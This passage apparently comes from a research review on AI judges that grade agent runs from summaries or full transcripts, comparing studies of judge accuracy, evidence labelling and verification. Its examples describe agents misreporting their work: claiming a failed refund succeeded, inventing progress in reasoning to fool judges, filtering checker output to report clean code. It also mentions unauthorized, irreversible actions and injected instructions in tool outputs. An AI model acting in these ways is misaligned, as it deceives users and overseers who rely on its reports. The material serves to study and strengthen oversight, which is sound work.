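Removing the agent's reasoning from the judge's input can make good work harder to recognize. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the unaltered reasoning, most of the judges passed fewer successful runs. The largest drop was 13 points, for o4-mini. This is probably because an action such as a click on a numbered element is hard to interpret without the agent's explanation of its purpose.

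Suppose that 800 of 1,000 runs are successful. A drop of 13 points would make o4-mini reject another 104 of them. Rewritten reasoning raised its false-pass rate by about 7.5 points, or 15 of the 200 failed runs. Removing the reasoning would therefore make o4-mini reject about seven more good runs for each false pass it prevented, even if every agent misreported its work as persistently as the rewritten reasoning did. The ratio would be better for GPT-4o, which the claims misled far more often. It also depends on the agent, since Cui and colleagues found that adding the agent's text made a judge slightly more accurate on a strong agent's runs and slightly less accurate on a weak agent's.

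An agent's reasoning can also reveal errors that the tool log does not show. Suppose the refund agent could not find the customer's order and refunded a similar one. The log would show a valid order and a successful payment, but the agent might admit in its reasoning that it had guessed. Removing the agent's text would hide the error and make the refund look ordinary.

Removing only the last message is a milder option and gave Advani's best result. But the customer reads that message and acts on it, so it is part of the agent's work. A judge that never sees it cannot catch false promises like those Mohammadi inserted into replies. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the task and the accuracy of the report separately. A pipeline could do this by judging the outcome from a record without the last message, then comparing the message with that outcome. In the refund run, the judge would find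 first that the refund failed, then that the agent misinformed the customer.

### Labeling claims and observations

A summary can keep the agent's statements if it labels them. The refund run might produce these entries:

| Statement | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The refund call returned an error. | Observed | The refund tool's output at step 41 |
| No later refund call succeeded. | Observed | The tool log from step 42 onward |
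| The refund went through. | Claimed | The agent's last message |

The log already records whether each piece of text came from the agent, the user or a tool, so a program can add these labels before the summarizer reads the transcript. The summarizer then has to copy the labels into the summary, which is easier than deciding what counts as evidence. A judge that can open the transcript can also use the column listing the basis for each claim to find the relevant passage.

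Jiang and colleagues similarly prompt the summarizer to mark a run with only a final answer as low-evidence. But the summaries serve as an agent's memory, so this does not show whether such labels would affect a judge's verdict.

Tests of warnings suggest that labels would help only partly. *Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that told judges not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on its actions and the screenshots. When the reasoning included invented progress, the prompt cut the increase in GPT-4o's false-pass rate from 27 points to 18, and the increase for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini from 7.5 to 3. For Pixtral, a smaller model, the increase fell only from 36 to 32. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts and letting the judge reason for longer also reduced the increase but did not eliminate it. Measures that made judges harder to mislead generally also made them reject more successful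 runs, so some of the improvement came from stricter judging rather than from better distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

The judge also needs an instruction for handling outcomes that only the agent has reported. Mohammadi gave one judge only the request and reply, and told it not to flag a run merely because it could not verify a step. That was reasonable in an experiment that measured false alarms, but a judge with the same instruction would pass the refund run if the summary included the agent's claim and omitted the error. Allowing the judge to return "unverified" would keep such runs separate from confirmed successes.

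Another option is to check the agent's claims before the summarizer reads them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which splits a report into individual claims and compares each with the earlier record of the work. Its prompts cover the kinds of error they had found in the admitted cases. Using GPT-6 Astra, it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. When the researchers just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, although the models are newer and the task is different.

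FaithDetector sometimes wrongly flags claims because it requires too much proof. One agent reported that installing a package had created a lock file, as such installations normally do. The detector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file existed. A pipeline with the same standard might reject an accurate report of a refund because the agent never looked up the payment afterward. For most tools, an ordinary success response should be enough evidence that the action worked.

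### Accepting only tool output as proof

The strictest rule lets the judge read the agent's text but not count it as evidence. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that operate phones, computers and websites. It divides the work among four model roles. A selector picks the steps that determine whether the task succeeded, a verifier compares screenshots from before and after each step, a reviewer looks for risks that the others missed, and a judge gives the verdict. The verifier's prompt allows it to use the agent's reasoning "only to infer intent, never as evidence".

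Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,409 runs, about half of them successful. The full system had a precision of 92.8% and passed 82.3% of the successful runs. When they removed the verifier and treated every selected step as correct, precision fell to 77.2% and the share of successful runs passed rose to 90.1%. The verifier's screenshot check reduced false passes from about 186 to 45 but increased wrongly rejected runs from about 69 to 124. It also raised accuracy from 81.9% to 88.0%, so it did more than make the judge stricter. Because the experiment removed the whole verifier, it does not show how much of the gain came from the rule about evidence.

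The system still depends on the agent's text in other ways. The selector reads it when choosing which steps to check, so a misleading account could keep the verifier from checking the step that failed. OS-Themis passed only 39% to 54% of the successful runs from *AgentRewardBench*, depending on the model, while the ordinary judges in the same comparison passed 74% to 90%. Li and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to runs that contained actions but no written reasoning. If they are right, the system still needs the agent's reasoning to explain its actions, even though it does not accept that reasoning as evidence.

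A verifier that looks at the evidence can still misread it. In one example, an agent had to add "Hello, World!" to a note. It typed a lowercase "w", did not save the file, and declared the task complete. The verifier looked at the screenshots and reported that the capitalization was correct. The system reached the correct verdict only after the reviewer questioned the capital letter, whether the file had been saved, and the cursor position. This process takes a lot of compute, averaging 14 model calls and about 165,000 input tokens per run.

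The judge's rubric can instead specify the required evidence, which takes fewer resources. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a model revise a general rubric by studying runs with known outcomes. The new rubric's criteria included errors in tool calls and whether the agent had completed the request. On 52 failed customer-service runs, it reduced false passes from nine to six. In one run that it caught, the booking tool had rejected the payment amount, but the agent had reported a successful booking. However, the small judge model rejected eight of the ten successful runs with either rubric, and the overall gain in agreement was not statistically significant.

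Even a strict rule about tool output needs to account for the agent's control over its tools. One coding agent in Yang and colleagues' study ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the output line giving the number of files checked. It then reported that everything was clean, but a later check found a formatting error. AppWorld's status field is an even plainer case, because the tool log shows only that the agent recorded "success", which is its own claim. A summarizer should therefore label such a status as claimed and report any filtering along with the output.

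## Experiments that compare shortened records with full transcripts

The most direct test of a summarize-then-judge pipeline would be to have the same judge grade the same runs twice, once from the full transcript and once from a summary. Sheshanarayana and Goli ran a similar test, but their shortened records contained no model-written summaries.

### Hiding part of a run

The experiments used runs with known correct verdicts. AgentProcessBench supplied 250 runs, and Plan-RewardBench supplied 441 pairs. Another 758 runs came from ATBench, which tests whether a judge recognizes unsafe runs, and 754 from AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the tool outputs that an agent reads. Seven models judged each item from the full transcript and from up to three shortened versions. One version replaced a block of tool calls and their results with a single higher-level action. Another presented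 the block as work the agent had delegated. The third, which corresponds to compaction, removed an earlier part of the run but kept recent events, including the last tool call and its result. In all three, a program replaced the hidden events with a marker, so the judge could tell that something was missing.

When tool calls were hidden, the judges gave a wrong verdict or none in 31.0% of the cases they had judged correctly from the full transcript. The figure was 30.9% when delegated work was hidden and 20.3% under compaction. Compaction probably did less harm because the judge could still see how the run ended.

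The judges worked in four ways. The first group gave a verdict directly. The second had to decide first whether the visible evidence was sufficient, and could abstain if it was not. The third audited the second group's verdicts without new evidence, and the fourth could ask for the hidden events. The table shows the share of initially correct verdicts that each method lost.

| Method | Tool calls hidden: wrong verdict | Tool calls hidden: no verdict | Compaction: wrong verdict | Compaction: no verdict |
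|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 15.8% | 0.7% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Evidence check | 10.6% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Evidence check and audit | 9.4% | 39.9% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| Can ask for hidden events | 17.5% | 7.5% | 13.2% | 5.0% |
| All methods | 13.4% | 17.7% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

Direct judges lost the fewest verdicts, but nearly all their losses were wrong verdicts. On the two benchmarks with pass-or-fail verdicts, they reversed 41.3% of their correct rejections and only 6.6% of their correct acceptances, so hiding evidence mostly produced false passes. Under the published pass/fail prompt, the judge may give a pass only if the evidence supports it and must not assume that hidden events went well or badly. A judge that could not see the refund error at step 41 could easily give a false pass, even with careful instructions.

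### Wrong verdicts and abstentions

The evidence check reduced wrong verdicts but made the judge abstain much more often. Out of 1,000 initially correct verdicts, a direct judge got 158 wrong and abstained on 7 when tool calls were hidden. A judge with the evidence check got 106 wrong and abstained on 240, which is about 4.5 additional abstentions for each wrong verdict avoided. Under compaction, the ratio was about three to one. The comparison is rough because the two methods did not start with the same set of correct verdicts.

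Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens after an abstention. If a person or a more expensive judge then reads the full transcript, an abstention takes some extra time or money, while a false pass may go unnoticed. The evidence check also helped most with the more dangerous error. Judges using it reversed 29.4% of their correct rejections, compared with 41.3% without it.

Dropping abstentions from a benchmark can bias the score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 800 of 1,000 tasks, and the judge abstains on 80 of the successes and 100 of the failures. Even if all the other verdicts are correct, the measured success rate will be 720 out of 820, or 88%, instead of 80%. Reports therefore need to give the abstention rate next to the score, preferably with a second estimate that counts every abstention as a failure.

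Asking judges to reconsider did not help much. When they audited the first verdict on a shortened record, they corrected 8.7% of the wrong or missing verdicts and overturned 28.5% of the correct ones. Many of the overturned verdicts became abstentions, which may be the right response to a record with a visible gap. But the audit also produced slightly more wrong verdicts under compaction than the evidence check alone.

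### How much of the loss comes from missing evidence

Sheshanarayana and Goli started with verdicts that were correct on the full transcript, so these losses leave out any wrong verdicts that became correct. A judge whose answers vary would also lose some correct verdicts if it read the same transcript twice. The losses therefore do not show that accuracy fell by 20 or 31 percentage points.

Their restoration test gives an idea of how large this effect is. When they put the hidden events back, the judges recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but also lost 5.2% of the verdicts that had survived the shortening. For compaction, the figures were 79.8% and 4.9%. The share of initially correct verdicts that were correct after restoration was therefore

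0.203 × 0.798 + 0.797 × 0.951 ≈ 0.92

Even with every event restored to the record, the judges failed to repeat 8% of their correct verdicts, compared with 20.3% when the events were missing. The missing evidence accounts for the difference of about 12 points. By the same calculation, it accounts for about 24 of the 31 points when tool calls are hidden.

A smaller experiment with two of the models supports the same conclusion. When Sheshanarayana and Goli asked the judges again with the same shortened record, the judges recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the order of the actions and the names of the tools, but not the inputs or results, raised recovery to between 34.0% and 53.9%. Restoring the events exactly raised it to between 73.6% and 82.5%. The middle condition resembles a bare summary of the refund run, in which the judge learns that the agent called the refund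 tool but not what the tool returned.

They also varied how much of the evidence in a block was hidden. Hiding 75% instead of 25% raised the losses in all four combinations of model and benchmark, but only by 3.4 to 8.1 points. Losses were already between 16.9% and 24.3% when 25% was hidden. Some of that must come from the judges' own variability, and the marker itself may also have made their judgments less consistent.

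A model-written summary would probably keep some of the facts that these markers replaced, so a pipeline might lose fewer verdicts. But a summary usually reads like a complete account, which gives the judge no reason to abstain, so a larger share of the remaining losses could be wrong verdicts rather than abstentions. The summary could also add unsupported statements, which a marker cannot do.

### Why full-context judging is not a gold standard

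A judge's verdict on the full transcript can also be wrong. In the same experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash judged full transcripts with a balanced accuracy, for which guessing would give 50%, of 76.5% on AgentDojo and only 56.9% on ATBench. A summary that led to the same verdicts would reproduce all those mistakes. Agreement with full-transcript verdicts is therefore a poor substitute for comparison with verdicts known to be correct.

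Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied judges of coding agents. Their main set has 154 runs in which GPT-5.4 tried to fix issues in open-source Python projects. Official tests, hidden from the agent, showed that 101 of the results were defective, most often because the agent had left out required behavior. Six models judged the runs from different inputs, including the patch alone, the full transcript and an organized packet of evidence.

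None of the six judges achieved its best balance between catch rate and over-rejection when reading the full transcript. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of the omissions in the code when given that transcript. Some of the other inputs included the official test results, which the transcript did not contain, so the comparison is weaker evidence for summarizing than it would otherwise be. The results still show that a judge can miss what the agent failed to do even when it has the whole record.

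The packet listed the changed code, the task's requirements and possible problems that nobody had confirmed. On 32 runs, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects from the patch alone and rejected almost no acceptable patches. With the packet, it caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. The gap between the two rates shrank from about 27 points to 5, so the packet made the judge reject more patches without making it better at telling good ones from bad ones.

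The packet for a correct patch to a PHP formatting tool shows how such suspicion can arise. It included a warning that the log contained failures with no later success, but the tests had failed to run only because the testing program was missing from the machine. A summarizer could make the same mistake by reporting "the tests failed" without the reason.

On the remaining 122 runs, the researchers compared the packet with a record that included the official test results. They chose its format for each judge on the first 32 runs.

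| Judge | Packet: catch rate | Packet: over-rejection | Test results: catch rate | Test results: over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the packet, no judge's catch rate exceeded its over-rejection rate by more than 10 points. Even the smallest judge was nearly perfect when given the test results. But the same tests defined which patches were correct, so their results almost reveal the answer. These scores are best read as an upper limit that no real pipeline could be expected to reach. If a record contains a short, reliable statement of the decisive fact, a small judge can usually use it.

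Llama-3.1-8B sometimes misread even that statement. On a separate set of 61 correct patches, it rejected ten while citing evidence that the official tests had passed. In one case, it apparently confused the bug described in the task with the test results. The two larger judges in that comparison made no such rejections.

### A judge with all the logs

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more evidence would help a judge that already had the full transcript. The benchmark records each run in three places: the transcript, the logs of the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the final state. Programs check these records for forbidden actions and for failures to recover from tool errors. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript, including every tool call, and the grader's source code. Gemini missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the programs had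 found and 15 of 118 recovery failures.

They then added the complete service logs. The judge still missed the same 12 safety violations, missed one more recovery failure than before, and raised false alarms on 2 of 50 clean cases, up from none. The missed violations included unauthorized transactions and irreversible actions taken before the user confirmed them. Two human reviewers, who did not know which grader had flagged each case, decided that all 12 were real.

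The miss rate of 44% is imprecise because it comes from only 27 cases. When Ye and colleagues extended the test from five agents to 14, the judge, still without the service logs, missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 39%. They call this kind of judging "trajectory-opaque", which is confusing because the judge did read the trajectory. It lacked a reliable way to apply the rules. A program could find every violation in the count, so the test does not show how programs and judges compare on faults that are hard to express as rules.

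A more complete summary would not have helped with these violations, but a program that checked the rule and wrote the result into the record might have. The judge did better on recovery failures, which often appear in the transcript as error codes. The error at step 41 of the refund run is of this easier kind, provided it reaches the judge.

### Shortened records of phone runs

For agents that operate a phone, most of the evidence is in the screenshots, and judging methods differ in how many they use. Wang and colleagues, who found that training with less accurate judges produced weaker agents, also compared six judging methods on MobileJudgeBench, their collection of 931 phone runs with human verdicts. The table gives each method's accuracy with each of five judge models.

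| What the judge read | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.6V | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 90.9% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| All screenshots, with the actions marked on them | 89.8% | 90.6% | 84.7% | 82.2% | 80.1% |
| Last screenshot, its screen elements and a step-by-step summary | 89.3% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
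| Actions and screen elements, mainly as text | 87.7% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| Screenshots checked against a list of subgoals | 83.7% | 78.1% | 81.3% | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| Last screenshot and its screen elements | 83.8% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 81.5% |

The method in the first row is a simple baseline that the researchers designed. It was the most accurate with three of the five models and within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. It was significantly better than the more elaborate methods in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly worse in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per run, a sixth as many as the method with all the screenshots.

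The baseline probably left out very little, so this result is not a clear win for a mechanically shortened record. A version with only the last screenshot used about 1,000 tokens. If up to 48 screenshots added only 2,500 more on average, most runs must have had far fewer than 48 screens. The baseline would then usually have shown the judge every step at low resolution. Shrinking the images further, to fit up to 192 screenshots within the same total number of pixels, lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points with both models tested.

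Dropping screens had a larger effect. The baseline was about 2 to 7 points less accurate with only the last screenshot than with up to 48, depending on the model. The method that added a step-by-step summary to the last screenshot beat the one without a summary by 3.4 to 8.8 points, which suggests an outline of the steps can replace some of the missing screens. But the two methods also used different prompts, so the summary may not account for the whole difference.

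Some existing judges relied too heavily on the end of the run. The researchers examined 48 runs that at least four of the five existing methods had misjudged with GPT-5-mini. In 12 of them, the judges focused on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had completed the task earlier. A summary that describes mainly the final state could cause the same error.

Differences in accuracy of this size affect which agent looks best. Across the 30 combinations of method and model, more accurate judges ranked agents in an order closer to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between accuracy and ranking quality. Precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded, had a correlation of 0.00 with ranking quality. One reason may be that a strict judge can have high precision and still reject many successful runs, perhaps more often for some agents than for others. Accuracy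 and ranking quality were measured on the same 931 runs, so their correlation is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new runs.

The earlier *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan et al., 2024) compared a judge that looked at screenshots directly with one that read a model's descriptions of them. Neither was consistently more accurate. The models are now old, but the second judge is an early example of one that depends on another model's account of the evidence.

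### Summaries of documents

Two studies outside agent evaluation compared model-written summaries with the full text. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarize each document in about 80 or 120 tokens without seeing the search query. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then judged how relevant the document was to the query, using either the summary or the full document. The documents came from three collections prepared for TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, and human assessors had already labeled them.

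The table shows how well the judges agreed with the human assessors on whether a document was relevant. The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Input | 2019 collection | 2020 collection | 2024 collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full document | 0.513 | 0.474 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4o | 120-token summary | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.386 |
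| GPT-4o | 80-token summary | 0.522 | 0.487 | 0.389 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full document | 0.295 | 0.255 | 0.120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 120-token summary | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80-token summary | 0.320 | 0.100 | 0.032 |

For GPT-4o, the summaries were as good as the documents, and perhaps slightly better. Its labels also ranked search systems in nearly the same order as the human labels did, whichever input it read. Llama did a little better with the longer summaries than with the full documents, but on the two later collections its agreement collapsed with the shorter ones. In those cases, it called far too many documents relevant. On the 2020 collection, it labeled 30% of the documents irrelevant, while the human assessors labeled 68% irrelevant. (A second measure in the paper, Cohen's kappa, favors full documents for Llama on the later collections, but those values are hard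 to reconcile with the reported label counts.)

The first two collections hardly test summarizing, because their documents are so short that using summaries reduced the judge's total input only from 3.2 to 3.1 million tokens in one and from 4.1 to 3.8 million in the other. Documents in the 2024 collection averaged about 363 tokens, so an 80-token summary was between a fifth and a quarter of the original length. Reducing a 100,000-token agent run to 500 tokens, or 0.5% of its length, is a different kind of task.

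On the 2024 collection, the 80-token summaries lowered the cost of judging from $35.10 to $22.50. The total savings were smaller, because those figures exclude the cost of having GPT-4o read every document once to write the summaries.

### Summaries of conversations

The second study, Hayashi and Shin's *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), used records closer in length to agent runs. It asked 180 questions about synthetic chat histories that averaged 157,000 characters, or about 32,000 tokens. For each question, a model had to choose which of four replies best suited the user. The researchers call this model a judge, although it doesn't grade finished runs. The correct choice usually depended on a preference the user had mentioned somewhere in the history.

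They compared the full history with several shorter inputs of similar size. One was a summary that GPT-5.6-terra wrote without seeing the question. For another, a small model selected the sentences most similar to the user's latest request, and a program put them back in their original order.

| What the judge read | Share of the history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
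| Beginning of the history | 4.8% | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Model-written summary | 5.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Selected sentences | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Full history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the relevant passage | 1.1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Both the summary and the selected sentences scored close to the full history with about 5% of its text. None of the differences was statistically significant, but 180 questions were too few to reliably detect a difference of several points.

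The last row is the best evidence in any of these studies that a long record can distract a strong judge. The full history already contained the relevant passage, yet both models did 15.6 points better when they read only that passage. No real pipeline can select evidence this well, because the researchers used the benchmark's annotations to find the passage.

The averages don't show a serious failure on 30 of the questions, where the user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. With both judges, the selected sentences did 16.7 points worse than the full history on these questions, and the summary did 33.3 points worse. A short record could keep the preference but leave out the request to forget it. On the other 150 questions, both kinds of short record did at least as well as the full history.

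Agent runs contain many such reversals. If the customer in the refund run asked for a card refund at step 20 but changed to store credit at step 50, a summary that kept only the first request would make a correct store credit refund look like an error. A summarizer therefore needs to keep a statement linked to whatever later changed it.

Summaries written without the question also missed details outside the main topic. One user talked mostly about art but had mentioned preferring modern skin-care products to traditional remedies. The summary covered the art in detail and omitted the skin-care preference, and both judges chose the wrong reply. Both chose correctly when given the selected sentences, which included the user's remark.

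### Why the results differ

Shortening a record removes distractions, but it can also remove the evidence. Let p be the probability that the decisive evidence survives. Let a_E be the judge's accuracy when it reads a short record with that evidence, a_0 its accuracy without the evidence, and a_F its accuracy on the full record. The accuracy on shortened records is then

a_S = p·a_E + (1 − p)·a_0

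and shortening helps if

p > (a_F − a_0) / (a_E − a_0)

Hayashi and Shin's results supply all these values if we treat the relevant passage alone as an ideal short record. The threshold is (43.3 − 20.0) / (58.9 − 20.0) = 0.60 for GPT-5.6-terra and 0.68 for Claude Opus 5.5. The selected sentences included at least part of the relevant passage for 61% of the questions, so the formula predicts accuracies of about 44% for GPT-5.6-terra and 51% for Claude Opus 5.5. The observed accuracies were 40.6% and 54.4%, which are close to the predictions for such a simple model.

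The same reasoning applies to a judge that flags faulty runs. With a summary, its paired discrimination is p·(c − f), so the summary is better than the full transcript only if p exceeds the full-transcript discrimination divided by (c − f). Mohammadi's step judge separated faulty from clean runs perfectly when the reply was unchanged, so no summary could improve its discrimination in that case. The smaller judge flagged nearly every run, so almost any summary that let it detect some of the faults would help.

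Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement between the studies. A document's relevance usually depends on its general topic, which a summary is likely to preserve even if it leaves out half the details. Whether an agent issued a refund can depend on a single error code. In the formula, p is therefore almost always high for judging relevance, but for checking a refund it can depend on whether the summarizer keeps one line.

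Which events are missing also matters. In the experiment with hidden events, compaction preserved the end of the run and reduced the number of correct verdicts less than hiding blocks of tool calls did. In the conversation study, the first 8,000 characters of the history were much less useful than a summary or selected sentences of about the same length. Readers therefore learn little about how well a pipeline will work if they are told only how much it shortens the record.

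Accuracy depends on the strength of both the judge and the summarizer. GPT-4o judged equally well from 80-token summaries, while Llama-3.1-8B did not, even though both read the same text. When Hayashi and Shin replaced GPT-5.6-terra with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the summarizer, accuracy fell by 11.7 points with one judge and 10.0 with the other. Haiku's summaries were shorter than requested, which may explain some of the drop.

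Longer summaries helped in both studies when the shorter ones were still missing information. In the conversation study, summaries of about 2,000 characters gave accuracies of 36.7% and 41.7%, while longer ones gave 43.3% and 50.0%. On the 2024 documents, raising the limit from 80 to 120 tokens increased Llama's agreement from 0.032 to 0.181 but made no difference for GPT-4o. The right length therefore depends on the judge as well as the record, and a team that switches to a cheaper judge should test its summaries again.

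## Letting the judge go back from the summary to the transcript

A pipeline that keeps the transcript can let the judge check the summary against it, using the summary to find relevant passages and the transcript as evidence. In experiments by Sheshanarayana and Goli, restoring hidden events recovered 85.5% of the verdicts that judges had lost. Access to the transcript could therefore recover many such verdicts, provided the judge reads the right part of it.

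### Summaries that cite their steps

The simplest way to link a summary to its transcript is to put a step number after each item. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes such summaries for people and models that review the work of coding agents. A reviewer usually sees the changed code and the agent's own description of it, but not the run that produced them.

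The proposed extractor takes the agent's messages and tool calls, numbers the steps, and sorts them into kinds such as searches, edits, reverted edits and test runs. It also records failing tests and exit codes (the numbers programs return to signal success or failure) from the tool outputs. Fixed rules then turn these events into items for the reviewer. For testing, the items list each check the agent ran after its last edit, what it executed, who wrote it, how it ended, and whether the agent changed it between runs. The output is a comment short enough to read beside the code. Every item cites the steps it is based on, and a label marks the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation.

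Recording who wrote each check helps because an agent can write a script that tests very little and then truthfully report that everything passed. Rules also have an advantage over a model because a program that recognizes a failing exit code will record it every time. But rules can only check claims that match recorded events, such as "the tests pass". For looser claims, Estes and colleagues suggest having a small model extract them first, which would bring back some of the risks of model-written summaries. They have not yet tested the design, but they plan to give each group of reviewers the code changes alone, the raw transcript or the extracted evidence, and mainly measure how often each group approves incorrect changes.

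Step numbers are useful only if they mean the same thing in every version of the record. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) describes a program that prints a full view and two shorter views of a run, all using the same line numbers. A search produces a short view containing only the matching blocks. Each block has a type label, such as "tool call" or "agent reasoning", and a pointer to its lines in the full record.

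### What a valid citation proves

In Estes and colleagues' design, a checker confirms that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text, but it does not necessarily check the claim drawn from that text. Suppose a summary of the refund run includes "The refund went through" and cites the agent's last message. The message exists and the quotation matches, but the claim is false. A citation to the tool log can also mislead. The summary could support "The agent issued the refund" by citing the call at step 41 and quoting the amount, but omit the error that the tool returned.

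*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, treats a citation as an assertion, possibly false, that a source supports a claim. Matching quotations does not detect what the survey calls citation errors, where the cited source does not support the claim, or attribution gaps, where a source supports the claim but the agent does not cite it.

A simple test of whether a passage supports a claim adds little protection. The test in *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) accepts a claim if the cited passage contains it or at least half of its distinct words, ignoring one-character words. It would accept the claim "The refund went through" when the cited passage is "The refund did not go through", because three of the claim's four words appear there.

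A model can compare meanings instead of words. The method in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) lists the claims in a whole run and grades the evidence for each as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. It should grade the evidence for the refund claim as conflicting, but only if the model considers both step 41 and the message the summary cites. A checker that opens only the cited step will miss evidence against the claim in other steps. Citations also don't help the judge find omissions, because the summary gives no step number for an error it leaves out.

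### Judges that request particular steps

A judge can instead start with a short record and ask for more when it is unsure. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge, which works in up to three stages, to evaluate phone agents. Most of the benchmark's tasks require an agent to remember something, such as a price it has to carry from one app to another, so the decisive screen may appear long before the end of the run.

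| Stage | What the judge reads | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The task, the action log and the last three screenshots | Pass, or go to the next stage |
| Text | The task, a model's description of every step and the last three screenshots | Pass, fail, or request earlier screenshots |
| Images | The earlier text and the requested screenshots | Pass or fail |

In the first stage, the judge reads a mechanically shortened record of the run and may pass the run only if that evidence leaves no doubt. The second stage adds a model-written account of the run. The prompt for this stage includes a warning that the descriptions may be incomplete and an instruction to list the steps whose screenshots the judge still needs. In the last stage, the judge must fail the run if any necessary information is still missing.

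Liu and colleagues scored the judge against human verdicts using F1, with a successful run as the positive result. On 78 runs from an older benchmark, SPA-Bench, the configuration they adopted scored 95.9% at $0.028 per run, while the best version of SPA-Bench's own judge scored 88.2% at $0.038. On 256 runs from the new benchmark, the same configuration scored 81.2%, and a more expensive set of models scored 93.1% at about three times the cost. The published percentages work out to 11 false passes among the 63 runs that the cheaper configuration passed, and 5 among the 66 that the other passed. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not show how much the requests for screenshots contributed.

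The triage stage would need to change for the refund run, which ends with the agent's false message. A judge that accepted that message would pass the run before reaching the later stages. The last screenshots of a phone run, by contrast, show the state of the device, which the agent cannot simply make up.

LangWatch's *How Judging Works* describes a similar design in a commercial testing tool. The judge always reads the conversation, along with a log of the agent's internal operations. If the log exceeds about 8,192 tokens, the judge instead gets an outline with the name and duration of each operation and any errors the software flagged. It can then open operations or search their contents, up to ten times by default. The outline is shortened mechanically, so it cannot contain an invented success. The judge would see a flagged error at step 41 in the outline, but if the refund tool returned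 its error as ordinary text in a response logged as normal, the judge would have to open the call to find it.

### Judges that search the run

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a judge that must find evidence for every verdict. Its input is the user's request, the agent's final response, the transcript, the final state of the environment and a list of criteria. A small model groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence and writes a short gist of the task. The judge can use the gist to guide its search but not as evidence.

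An investigator model searches the transcript and the final state, reads short excerpts, and proposes claims, each with the location of its source. A separate verifier retrieves each source. A program checks exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage checks anything that needs interpretation. The system accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it. If the search budget runs out, the criterion counts as unmet. The system outputs a verdict on each criterion and lists the evidence for it.

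Suppose that this judge starts with a summary stating only that the agent called the refund tool and told the customer the refund had gone through. The criterion is "The shop issued the refund". The search could go as follows:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Search the tool log for refund calls | The judge finds the call at step 41. |
| Read the call and its output | The tool returned an error. |
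| List any refund calls after step 41 | None succeeded. |
| Look up the order in the shop's final records | The records contain no refund. |
| Check these claims against their sources | The sources support all of them. |
| Decide the criterion | Unmet, citing the output at step 41, the later calls and the order record. |

The judge finds the error even though the summary omits it, because the criterion requires the judge to check the tool log. Searching by the tool's name is safer than searching for "error", since the output might contain only "declined" or a numeric code. It also lets a program list every later refund call, which is necessary because no single quotation can show that none succeeded. The search should distinguish tool outputs from the agent's text. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a search tool with this option for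 a model that compares several runs of one task. The prompt tells the model to locate a claim in the tool responses and then read the surrounding steps.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal assistant, with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria. The strongest competing judge, Gandalf, scored 0.92 and cost more. Gandalf inspects the final state but does not normally read the transcript.

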